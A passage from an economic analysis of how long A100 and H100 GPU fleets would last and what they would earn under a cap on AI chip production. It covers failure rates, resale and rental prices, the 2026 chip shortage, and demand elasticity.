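The A100 and H100 each have up to 512 spare rows of memory that can replace rows that go bad. Cui and colleagues point out that the H100s at Delta have the same number of spares as the A100s for 2.4 times as much memory. An H100 there had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years on average, compared with once every 32 years for an A100. At that rate, a typical H100 would never use up its spares. Yet eight times in 146 days, an H100 had no usable spare for a bad row, presumably because the errors clustered in one part of a faulty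 chip's memory. This never happened to the A100s. If such clusters become more common with age, H100s will have shorter lives than A100s.

How long the hardware lasts would also depend on which spare parts the law allowed. Seven of the eight hardware failures in DumpsterCluster were in CPUs and network cards, which a cap on accelerators would presumably leave on sale. Replacement memory and GPU boards are less certain to stay available. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* records three rounds of rework on Titan's GPUs, and if a rule had frozen the supply of GPU boards, a faulty resistor might have shut the machine down permanently. Regulators would have a reason to restrict boards, because a company with a hidden store of processors could use the boards to assemble new accelerators. Regulators could compromise by letting owners exchange each dead GPU or board for a replacement, so that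 the total never grew.

An owner who expects a cap can prepare for failures. Cao and colleagues kept 10% more GPUs than they needed and did their own repairs, since their second-hand hardware came with no vendor support. Better cooling may also help. On Titan, GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, and the Oak Ridge researchers linked reliability to how well the heat escaped. Running chips cooler, or a little slower, makes more sense when the owner cannot replace them.

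Nvidia could end software support while the hardware still works. If it supports each generation for eight years, as it did Volta, the V100's generation, the A100 will lose support in 2028 and the H100 in 2030. Old versions of CUDA would keep working, but owners would not get later fixes, which can improve reliability. Cui and colleagues think better drivers partly explain why Delta's H100s had so few faults outside their memory.

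Owners can replace some of this support themselves. Cao and colleagues wrote their own software to run language models on V100s, because the standard packages suited newer GPUs with faster connections between them. They were a few researchers with 128 GPUs, and a company with 100,000 would spend far less per chip on the same work. Nvidia might sell long-term support for old chips under a total ban, but under a limit on the number of chips it would have more reason to focus on its latest products.

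### How a fleet shrinks without replacements

If a fleet loses a fixed share x of its chips each year and the owner cannot replace them, the share left after t years is (1 − x)^t. For the owner of 10,000 H100s this gives:

| Yearly loss | Left after five years | Left after ten years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, close to the Delta H100s | 9,510 | 9,044 | 69 years |
| 4%, the Titan average | 8,154 | 6,648 | 17 years |
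| 9%, the misreading of Llama 3 | 6,240 | 3,894 | 7.3 years |
| 30%, the *GATE* assumption | 1,681 | 282 | 1.9 years |

The 69 years in the first row is unrealistic, because no electronic part keeps a constant failure rate for that long. Reliability engineers expect failures to follow a "bathtub" curve, with many at first, few in the middle and more again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the first two stages at Delta but no upward trend yet. If the H100s lost 1% a year for five years and 9% a year for the next five, 5,935 would be left after ten years.

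The owner would have to keep some of the working chips as spares and could not rent them all out. Cui and colleagues estimate that a month-long job using all 608 of Delta's H100s would need about 5% more GPUs as spares, and Cao and colleagues kept 10%. At a loss of 1% a year, the owner could rent out between 8,200 and 8,600 of the 9,044 H100s left after ten years. Small jobs need fewer spares than large training runs, so the owner would probably shift ageing chips towards running finished models.

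MIRI's remark that the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years" may be a fair description of how long companies have chosen to keep them, but it looks wrong as a physical limit. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. A 1% yearly loss would leave 18.3 million of them after ten years, while a 30% loss would leave about 570,000. Even at the 9% yearly loss that comes from misreading Meta's data, more than 60% would still be running after five years. A government that stopped production and waited for existing chips to wear out would probably wait a decade or more, unless the chips had a shared fault like Titan's or the government also restricted repairs.

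Like the discount rate, the failure rate matters most to the owner if a cap holds rents up. In the valuation example, losing 9% of chips a year would reduce the value of an H100 by about 30%, from $75,600 to $52,700, if rents stayed flat, but by only 11% if rents fell 30% a year.

The flat-rent example also assumes the H100 will run for ten more years. For one installed in late 2022, that means a total life of about fourteen years, longer than any recorded service life described here. A total life of ten years is easier to defend, since Jean Zay's operators plan on it and cloud providers have kept older GPUs in service for nearly as long. The oldest H100s would then have about six years left and be worth about $54,000 each if rents stay flat and few fail.

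## What resale prices of A100s and H100s show

Someone who pays $20,000 for a used H100 presumably expects it to earn at least that much in present value, after running costs. The resale price therefore reflects buyers' forecast of future rents, and a fleet owner can use it to check the valuation formula. But these buyers assume that better chips will keep arriving, so the price doesn't show what the same H100 would sell for under a cap.

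The owner can infer the forecast from the resale price by solving the formula for the rate at which rents fall. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, puts the price of a used server with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, or $18,750 to $22,500 per GPU. With the inputs of the earlier example, an H100 is worth that much if rents fall 25% to 30% a year. A price of $30,000 would imply a fall of 18% a year, and a price of $15,000 a fall of 37%.

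Published prices for the A100 in early 2026 differ by a factor of ten, partly because they refer to different things, so it is hard to know which one to use.

### Reading a second-hand price

Most published figures are asking prices. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a new index for eight-GPU servers notes that there are no public price lists and that used hardware is sold through brokers. The index tracks the median asking price. The only public records of completed sales of data-centre GPUs seem to be individual eBay listings marked as sold. Big Data Supply's *Selling AI GPUs*, a reseller's guide, recommends using those listings after excluding empty boxes, broken cards and bundles.

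The rental market gives a rough idea of how far asking prices can exceed the prices people pay. In October 2026 the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Philpot warns that private sales of used GPUs can also close well below the listed price.

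The price of a bare GPU also leaves out the server it needs. Cao and colleagues, who built the cluster of used V100s, put the cost of its 128 GPUs at $7,680 in March 2026, but the whole cluster would cost about $22,000, even with second-hand servers and networking. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports, based on early transaction data, that complete eight-GPU servers also sell about four times as fast as single cards. Barkr sells collateral valuations to lenders, so it has an interest in GPUs looking like dependable collateral.

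Resale prices also depend on condition. A used GPU is sold as is, while a refurbished one has passed tests and may carry a warranty. Philpot estimates that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones, presumably as a share of the price of a new one.

Sources differ widely on A100 resale prices. For April 2026, the top of the range in Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) is less than half the bottom of Barkr's range. The largest offer was a decommissioned supercomputer with 9,600 A100s, which a vendor listed for $60 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

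| Price per A100 | What was on offer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | Used board with eight GPUs, asking price on eBay | Philpot |
| $1,900 | 40 GB model, eBay listing | Cao and colleagues |
| $2,800–4,500 | Used, memory not stated | Standard Mobile Company |
| $5,800 | 80 GB model, GPU only | Cao and colleagues |
| $6,250 | Share of the 9,600-GPU cluster, including its CPUs and racks, asking price | Tom's Hardware |
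| $7,800 | 40 GB model, refurbished, asking price | Philpot |
| $10,000–15,000 | Memory and condition not stated | Barkr |
| $18,900 | 80 GB card, asking price | Philpot |

The $1,900 and $5,800 figures come from the same paper and month. Memory probably explains much of the gap, since an 80 GB A100 can run models that do not fit on a 40 GB one. Barkr finds that resale prices follow memory more closely than computing speed, and that an H200 with 141 GB may sell for twice as much as an H100 with 80 GB.

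Cao and colleagues also price a used H100 without a server at $18,500, 3.2 times their price for an 80 GB A100. In their tests the H100 did only about 2.3 times as much work. A buyer might still pay the extra because the H100 uses less electricity for the same work and should stay useful for longer.

### The fitted price curves

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to second-hand prices of two GPUs:

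P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price and t is the number of months since release. τ is the time the price takes to fall to 37% of P₀. If β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage of its price every year, and if β is above 1, that percentage grows as the chip ages.

| GPU | Launch price | τ | β | Price in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 16 GB | $10,000 | 48.3 months | 2.43 | $60 |
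| A100 40 GB | $12,000 | 61.7 months | 4.66 | $1,900 |

Both values of β are well above 1. On the A100's curve, the chip loses 20% of its remaining value in its fourth year, 43% in its fifth and 69% in its sixth. If the curve held, an A100 would sell for about $180 by May 2027.

Cao and colleagues link the accelerating loss to obsolescence as new hardware arrives. But the loss can accelerate even when hardware improves at a steady pace. In the earlier example where rents fall 30% a year, the H100 loses 44% of its remaining value in the first year, 50% in the second and 61% in the third. The percentage rises because the rent gets closer to the running cost and the chip has fewer earning years left.

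The curves are based on a few eBay listings. There are no data for the first three or four years after release, because bulk prices are not available while hyperscalers are still running the chips. For those years, the curve is only a formula joining the launch price to much later prices. A flexible curve can closely fit so few points, so the almost perfect fit for both GPUs is weak evidence for the curves.

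The V100 curve also has a problem with dates. It gives a price of about $715 for May 2024, when the team paid $215 per GPU. It would match that purchase and another at $170 in July 2024 almost to the dollar if both had happened a year later, so the fit may have dated them a year too late. The launch price, the $215 purchase and the $60 price, taken at their stated dates, imply that the V100 lost about 47% of its value a year in its first six years and 50% a year after that, so the decline barely accelerated.

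Barkr describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which a GPU loses 30% to 40% of its list price in the first year and then holds its value for two to four years. Both accounts could be right, since Cao and colleagues have no early prices. A GPU's price might drop at first, level off, and then fall steeply once the GPU is five or six years old. In that case, the oldest H100s would be close to the steep decline.

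### H100 prices since 2023

Used H100s peaked above $40,000 in late 2023, according to Barkr. Philpot puts the peak at $50,000 in mid-2024, when Barkr thinks supply was returning to normal. *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, describes H100s on sale in a Shenzhen electronics market for $23,000 to $30,000, some time after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. If buyers in a restricted market could pay that little, $50,000 was probably an exceptional price.

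The sources disagree even about whether prices rose or fell in 2025. Dataku, an anonymous price tracker, followed listings on four broker sites and reported that the average H100 fell from $32,500 in January to $19,500 in July. Barkr's index of used GPU prices, which adjusts for the mix of models, rose over the first half of the year, reaching 113.9 in June (July 2024 = 100). The index covers all GPUs, so other models may have risen while the H100 fell. But Barkr also describes the H100's decline as gradual, which is inconsistent with the 40% drop in six months that Dataku reported. Neither source publishes its underlying sales.

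Barkr's index then rose from 105.5 in December 2025 to a record 118.2 in March 2026, as H100 rents were also recovering. Barkr put a used H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 that spring, well above the $18,500 that Cao and colleagues give for March. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by the reseller HOBI, also cites a lower range than Barkr's, at $15,000 to $20,000. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026), published in September, gives the most recent range, $15,000 to $28,000. That range is based on asking prices and sellers' indicative ranges, which are too imprecise to show whether H100s kept gaining value after March.

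At $15,000 to $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would sell for $150 million to $300 million, if the owner could sell that many without driving down the price. That roughly matches the earlier valuations that assumed rents would fall 18% to 30% a year. No recent resale price outside China would bring the total close to the $756 million that flat rents would justify, so buyers still seem to expect H100s to become obsolete.

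### What a strong resale market needs

Nvidia has pointed to the resale market in answer to critics who think that companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, lists three things that would have to be true for resale to justify a life of five or six years:

1. There are enough buyers to absorb the old chips at meaningful prices.
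2. New chips do not arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones.
3. Rents are firm enough to show real demand for old chips.

Kshirsagar thought the market met none of the three conditions in December 2025, when rents were low. By itself, a cap could meet only the condition on new supply, and how fully would depend on its design.

Kshirsagar compares the release of new GPUs to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Better chips lower the resale value of old GPUs even if Nvidia never cuts its prices. A total ban on new chips would end this effect once buyers had installed any stockpiles, while a limit on their number would only reduce it.

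The number of buyers is harder to predict. Kshirsagar argues that the market for old chips is a fraction of the size of Nvidia's data-centre business, which has sales of more than $115 billion a year, and that most companies rent computing power instead of running their own. Standard Mobile Company estimates that upgrades displaced $4.2 billion of used GPUs in 2025 and 2026 together. Demand may be larger. Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, said it had received requests for up to tens of thousands of GPUs, though these may not lead to purchases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

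A cap would send more buyers to the used market, unless the law also restricted who could buy. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for example, anyone assembling more than 16 H100s would need a monitored facility, which would rule out many buyers.

A cap wouldn't necessarily keep rents from falling either, because they also depend on demand. SemiAnalysis' contract prices show that H100 rents can recover without a cap.

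China offers the closest thing to a test of what happens when supply is cut. After a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, the price of servers with five-year-old A100s tripled to as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, the price per A100 rose from about $3,400 to $10,000. New hardware also became expensive. In November 2026, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

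The A100s had not improved, so their price rose because they had become scarcer, as might happen under a cap. But the increase is weak evidence of how much a cap would raise prices. These are black-market prices, which include compensation for the seller's legal risk, and the shortage was sudden and confined to one country. A global cap announced years ahead could raise prices by less, or by more if there were nowhere to smuggle chips from.

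### Why a chip can earn far more than it sells for

Kshirsagar gives an A100 rent of $1.35 an hour for December 2025. After running costs of $0.40 an hour, an A100 in use 70% of the time would earn about $5,800 a year. At that rate, a buyer would recover the price of a $1,900 40 GB model in four months and a $5,800 80 GB model in a year. The 40 GB model may rent for less, and the buyer also needs a server and a network. Even so, buyers would have bid the price up if used A100s were easy to put to work.

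Buyers of old chips may have nowhere to run them. The $0.40 running cost applies only if the buyer can find a data centre with spare power and cooling. Kshirsagar points out that the companies with such space are largely the same ones that are selling old chips, so there are few outside buyers. Barkr accordingly values an H100 server more highly in a working data centre with secure power than in a warehouse.

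Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues in *The Second Contract* that owners rarely move installed racks, because powered space is scarce. When a customer's contract ends, the owner rents the same rack to someone else. Published prices cover loose cards but not installed racks, so they describe a small and probably unrepresentative part of the world's GPUs.

Many owners could not sell their chips even if they wanted to. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion, lets the borrowing subsidiary sell surplus, obsolete or worn-out property in the ordinary course of business, but not GPU servers. A sale that broke this rule would let the lenders demand the whole loan back. Cape Fear Advisors found that loans to two other AI infrastructure companies, IREN and Nscale, also exclude GPU servers from the property the borrower may routinely sell.

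The lenders are relying mainly on rent. A later loan, which CoreWeave announced in August 2026, allows the company to renew its customers' contracts or rent the GPUs to others when those contracts end. If a cap tripled the resale price of GPUs, the subsidiary with the $3.1 billion loan would need the lenders' consent to sell its servers, or would have to repay the loan first, with an extra charge before May 2029. Otherwise it would benefit only through higher rents as its existing contracts came up for renewal.

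## What rental prices show, from the 2023 peak to the 2026 shortage

Rents on old GPUs rose in 2026, even though better chips kept arriving. Factories could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, and many customers rented old GPUs because they could not get new ones. No law limited production, but the shortage makes the 2026 rental market the closest thing to a test of how a production cap might affect installed chips.

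### Spot, on-demand and contract prices

The same GPU can have several rental prices at once. The spot price is what customers pay for capacity that is available now, and it moves with the market. The on-demand price is an hourly rate that a provider posts and rarely changes. A contract fixes the rent for months or years, and the customer often pays about a quarter of the total in advance.

Contracts account for most of the rental business by value, according to SemiAnalysis. AI labs sign the longest ones, for four or five years, to secure clusters that may draw 50 or 100 megawatts. One-year contracts attract smaller buyers and large buyers that need extra capacity, so their price is the most sensitive to a shortage. On-demand prices are a poor guide to shortages because providers hold them steady and let the share of GPUs in use vary, so when demand surges, GPUs can run out without the posted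 price changing.

Customers usually pay less per hour if they commit for longer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by revenue per megawatt. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts signed by IREN and Nscale bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in hardware and signing dates, but the gap also suggests that customers expect rents to fall.

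Three companies publish the main rent indices, and they measure different things. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers each month about contract prices, and reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It also publishes an hourly composite, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes as a weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces. The composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, and for the H100 it also includes the survey results.

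Ornn builds its index only from completed transactions (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Silicon Data collects prices from many rental platforms. When it launched its daily H100 index, it used 3.5 million price observations and adjusted for differences in how providers configure the GPUs (Silicon Data 2025). It tracks neocloud and hyperscaler prices separately. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the index from mid-2026, gives about $2.60 an hour for an H100 from a neocloud and $7.40 from a hyperscaler.

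The indices can also disagree about how prices are moving. According to the same guide, Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 in May 2026 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64. A sharp move in one index over a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that the whole market has changed.

All three companies have other business in this market. SemiAnalysis arranges some GPU rentals and sells its detailed price data. Ornn plans to launch futures on its index with Intercontinental Exchange, and Silicon Data has a similar plan with CME Group. The trading firms DRW and Jump led Silicon Data's first funding round, according to AIM Research's *Silicon Data’s Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable*. Futures and price data sell best when prices are volatile, so these companies have less reason to favour high rents than GPU owners do.

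### H100 rents since 2023

At their peak, H100s rented for more than $8 an hour, according to Kshirsagar's article for Princeton CITP. But customers who committed for a year paid far less even in 2023, as the history published by SemiAnalysis shows:

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
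| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

From the second half of 2023 to March 2026, the composite rental price fell by about 30% a year, while the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts fell by 9% a year. Much of the composite's fall was probably the loss of an early premium for getting an H100 immediately. Owners with contract customers never earned that premium, so their income fell more slowly than the composite.

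The 9% average also obscures a reversal. One-year rents fell by about 24% a year until October 2025, a rate midway between those of the two falling paths in the valuation example, then rose by 38% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35. The composite shows none of this recovery, even though on-demand H100s had sold out by February.

In December 2025, shortly before most of this increase, Kshirsagar concluded from Silicon Data's prices of $2.10 for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100 that rents for old chips had collapsed to operating cost plus a small margin. He expected that once Blackwell chips were available in quantity, H100s would be uneconomic in data centres short of power, whatever their rent.

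The claim about operating cost was doubtful even then. At a running cost of $0.40 an hour, the H100 rented for five times what it cost to run, and the A100 for more than three times. But rents were well below the $3.07 an hour that the buyer of a new $40,000 chip needed in the earlier example.

The forecast about Blackwell has also failed so far. By 21 November 2026, rents on Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* had risen 48% to $3.10 for the H100 and 21% to $1.64 for the A100 since Kshirsagar wrote. SemiAnalysis says most people in the industry had also expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell arrived.

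H100 rents have fluctuated. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that Ornn's price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. By mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions was back at $2.74, according to EconoTimes. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest weekly figure, $2.95 for 28 November, but does not name its index.

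| GPU | 17 December 2025, Silicon Data | 7 September 2026, Ornn | 21 November 2026, Silicon Data | 28 November 2026, EconoTimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 | – | $1.64 | – |
| H100 | $2.10 | $3.28 | $3.10 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | $4.56 | – | $6.88 |
| B200 | – | $6.75 | $6.94 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | – | $7.59 | $10.85 |

Rents on the newest chips, the Blackwell B200 and B300, are hard to measure. The two November sources differ on them by more than a third, though they roughly agree about the H100.

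Blackwell rents seem to have risen more than H100 rents. The venture investor Tunguz reports that the B200's rent on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, and by September it had reached $6.75, almost three times its March level. The median on-demand price of the H200, an H100 with more memory, had already risen from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank report on export rules.

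The rise in Blackwell rents helped H100 owners, because the rent on a new chip limits what customers will pay for an old one. In September, H100 rents seem to have exceeded that limit. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that a million tokens of output from Llama-2-70B, an older language model, cost $0.26 on a rented H100 and $0.16 on a rented B200, with both at full use. A customer who could choose freely would have taken the B200, so the high H100 rent suggests that many customers couldn't get a B200, or had work that suited the H100 better than this test did.

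### Contracts and long-term prices for old chips

Some owners have rented out old chips again at or near the original price. Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2025 that customers had immediately rebooked a batch of H100s at 95% of the expired contract's price, according to Tom's Hardware. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis was hearing of H100 renewals at the same rate agreed two or three years earlier, some for four more years.

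Renewing at an unchanged rate was more unusual for contracts signed in early 2023 than for those signed in mid-2024. In March 2026, one-year contracts cost $2.00 to $2.70. That range covers everything customers were paying in the second quarter of 2024, so a contract from then could renew at the same rate on ordinary terms. One-year contracts from the first half of 2023 cost $2.70 to $3.40, so an owner who renewed one of those at the old rate did better than most of the market.

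In August 2026, Intrator disclosed that CoreWeave had a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, which is evidence of a longer economic life. How much the contract adds to the value of those chips depends on the rent. Intrator said pricing for older generations was "at or above where it was years ago", but CoreWeave owns many of these chips and borrows against them, so it benefits when lenders believe prices have held up.

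Ornn's data cover more providers. Among the on-demand providers it tracks, the share of A100s in use rose from 74% on 1 March 2026 to 90% on 1 September. The number on offer also grew by 13%, so customers were renting about 37% more A100s, and the spot price still rose by 20%. Together, these increases are stronger evidence of demand than a high occupancy rate alone, because providers could have raised occupancy by withdrawing idle GPUs. The data do not cover A100s that companies own and use themselves.

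Ornn also estimates what each GPU would rent for under contracts of different lengths, and these estimates imply a forecast of later rents. If the rate for a three-year H100 contract is 68% of the one-month rate and the rate for a five-year contract is 60%, the fourth and fifth years must average about 47% of the one-month rate. That is equivalent to a steady fall of about 17% a year, close to the 18% path in the valuation example.

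| GPU | Five-year price, as a share of the one-month price | Implied rent in years four and five | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 60% | 47% | 17% |
| H200 | 44% | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 54% | 31% | 25% |
| B300 | 54% | 43% | 19% |

The A100 figure looks too high for most owners to get. If the one-month price were $1.64, a five-year contract would pay $1.31 an hour. After subtracting running costs and discounting at 10%, that income would be worth about $31,000 per GPU, but the highest A100 asking price found for early 2026 was $18,900. The contract would also end more than 11 years after Nvidia announced the A100, so some of the GPUs might fail before then. Ornn describes these prices as analysts' estimates, not offers that anyone could accept.

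### When an A100 is cheaper to use than an H100

Ornn attributes the A100's staying power to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whereas closed models run only where their developers allow. A company using an open-weight model can run it on whatever hardware is cheapest, and much of its work, such as testing models or running long tasks overnight, does not need quick answers.

The cost of a token is the GPU's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour, so a slow GPU can produce tokens more cheaply than a fast one if its rent is low enough. Ornn calculated this cost for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model is sparse, meaning it uses only a small share of its parameters, 5.1 billion, for each token.

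| Cost per million output tokens | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, full use | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, more typical use | $0.29 | $0.64 | $0.47 |
| Llama-2-70B, full use | $0.28 | $0.26 | $0.16 |
| Llama-2-70B, more typical use | $0.75 | $0.68 | $0.39 |

Running gpt-oss-120b cost less than half as much on the A100 as on the H100, and less than on the B200. Running Llama-2-70B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, cost slightly more on the A100 than on the H100, though that comparison relies on Ornn's estimate of the A100's speed.

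The A100's lead on gpt-oss-120b is so large that it is hard to believe. In Silicon Data's November figures, the A100's rent was 53% of the H100's. At that ratio, the A100's tokens would cost 44% as much as the H100's only if it produced about a fifth more tokens per hour, even though the H100 has faster processors and memory. Relative rents may have been different in September. Ornn also notes that the two results came from different testers using different software, and those differences could account for much of the A100's lead.

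In tests by Cao and colleagues, an H100 did about 2.3 times as much work as an A100. This gives a more cautious rule, that the A100 is cheaper for the same work whenever its rent is below 43% of the H100's. Its rent was above that level in both December 2025 and November 2026, so the A100's advantage probably depends on the model and the software. But an H100 shortage that raised only H100 rents would soon make A100s attractive for many more jobs, and their owners could then charge more too.

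### Why GPUs ran short

Demand grew abruptly around the start of 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and so use many more tokens than chatbots. Image and video generation and the spread of open-weight models also increased demand. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, whose coding agent was among the most popular, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

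Chipmakers could not respond quickly because a new factory takes years to build. TSMC and the main memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they remembered the glut that followed the pandemic shortage. By late 2025, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make many of the most advanced AI chips, were running at or above planned capacity. Its chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could supply.

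Memory was also scarce. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by more than 600% in 2025. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, according to SemiAnalysis, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. AI labs renewed the contracts on their H100 clusters, which kept those GPUs off the market and made the shortage worse for everyone else.

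Meta responded to the shortage by extending the planned lives of some older data centres, saying it could not get new servers fast enough. Meta uses its machines itself, so it had no rents to raise by exaggerating the shortage. CNAS and IFP both cite the shortage as a reason to limit chip exports to China, but their evidence on supply comes largely from public statements by chipmakers and their customers.

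### How far the shortage resembles a cap

Rents rose in 2026 because demand for computing power grew faster than supply, which supports the basic mechanism of a cap. But supply was still growing fast. CNAS estimated in May 2026 that production was more than tripling each year, and Epoch AI estimated similar growth in total capacity since 2022.

If demand had grown as much while production stood still, rents would presumably have risen by far more. But demand might not grow as much under a cap. AI companies rented GPUs in 2026 partly with money from investors who expected much stronger models. A treaty that also banned large training runs could lead those investors to withdraw some of their money, which would reduce demand.

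Buyers also expected the shortage to ease. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply would catch up with demand in 2027, though the head of SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. The expectation of more supply helps explain why long contracts stayed so much cheaper than short ones. A cap that buyers believed would last could raise long-term rents even if spot rents did not change. For example, if buyers stopped expecting H100 rents to fall, the five-year price could rise from 60% of the one-month price to nearly 100%, an increase of about two-thirds.

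Demand to buy new H200s was weak even while customers were renting every installed one. According to IFP, Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock. Most buyers with spare power and space seem to have preferred to wait for a Blackwell chip rather than pay roughly $30,000 for an H200. Under a total ban, there would soon be no newer chip to wait for, so the purchase price of old GPUs could rise more than it did in 2026.

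By late November 2026, supply seemed to be catching up with demand for some of the newest chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had fallen by 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many of these contracts, according to a machine-generated brief, 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026).

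Elon Musk replied that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs without very fast networks, and were still rising sharply for large, fast clusters. Musk has an interest in high rents because SpaceX rents out part of its large cluster, but SpaceX was also urgently looking for GB300s to rent for itself. If Musk is right, 10,000 H100s on one fast network could be worth more than the same number spread over many small sites.

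H100 rents were still rising slightly in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes. But if the extra supply of B300s continues, it should eventually lower what customers will pay for H100s too. Rents in an open market would then fall about a year after they began to rise, and a strict cap on chip production would prevent that decline.

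## Projecting rents under each kind of cap

Under a binding production cap, manufacturers cannot meet rising demand with more chips, so rents rise until enough customers use less or stop renting. How far rents rise depends on how fast demand grows, how much new capacity the law allows, and how readily customers cut back as prices rise.

### The rule for rent growth

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If it is the same at every price, the amount of computing power that customers want is:

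demand = A × p^(−ε)

Here p is the rent, ε is the elasticity and A is the level of demand at a fixed rent. Under a cap, the rent has to move until demand equals the supply that the law allows. Taking logarithms gives the yearly change:

growth in rent = (growth in A − growth in supply) ÷ ε

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly ratio, so growth of 50% counts as 0.405. Suppose demand at a fixed rent grows 50% a year, supply grows 10% and the elasticity is 1.5. Then (0.405 − 0.095) ÷ 1.5 = 0.207, so rents rise about 23% a year. If demand grows 20% a year and the elasticity is 2, with the same supply growth, rents rise about 4% a year.

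| Elasticity | Demand flat | Demand up 20% a year | Demand up 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −11% | +11% | +47% |
| 1.1 | −8% | +8% | +33% |
| 1.5 | −6% | +6% | +23% |
| 2.0 | −5% | +4% | +17% |

All the figures in the table are based on supply growing 10% a year. A low elasticity makes rents rise faster when demand grows faster than supply, and fall faster when demand grows more slowly.

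The rule applies only while the cap binds. If rents fell below the cost of owning a new chip, buyers would leave part of the quota unused, and supply would grow more slowly than the law allowed.

### How sensitive customers are to price

No one seems to have published an estimate of the elasticity of demand for GPU-hours. The closest evidence is estimates of elasticity with respect to the price of AI tokens, which range from almost zero to above one.

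Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the short-run elasticity is just above one, and they call this preliminary. They compared companies that sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so part of the response comes from customers switching to a cheaper seller. A cap would raise rents for every seller, so switching would help less. The short-run elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably below their estimate.

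Zhang and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 for the median model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers. They warn that this estimate is too low if expensive models have advantages that the data don't capture. An elasticity below one is also hard to reconcile with sellers maximizing profit, since a seller could raise its price, lose few customers and earn more.

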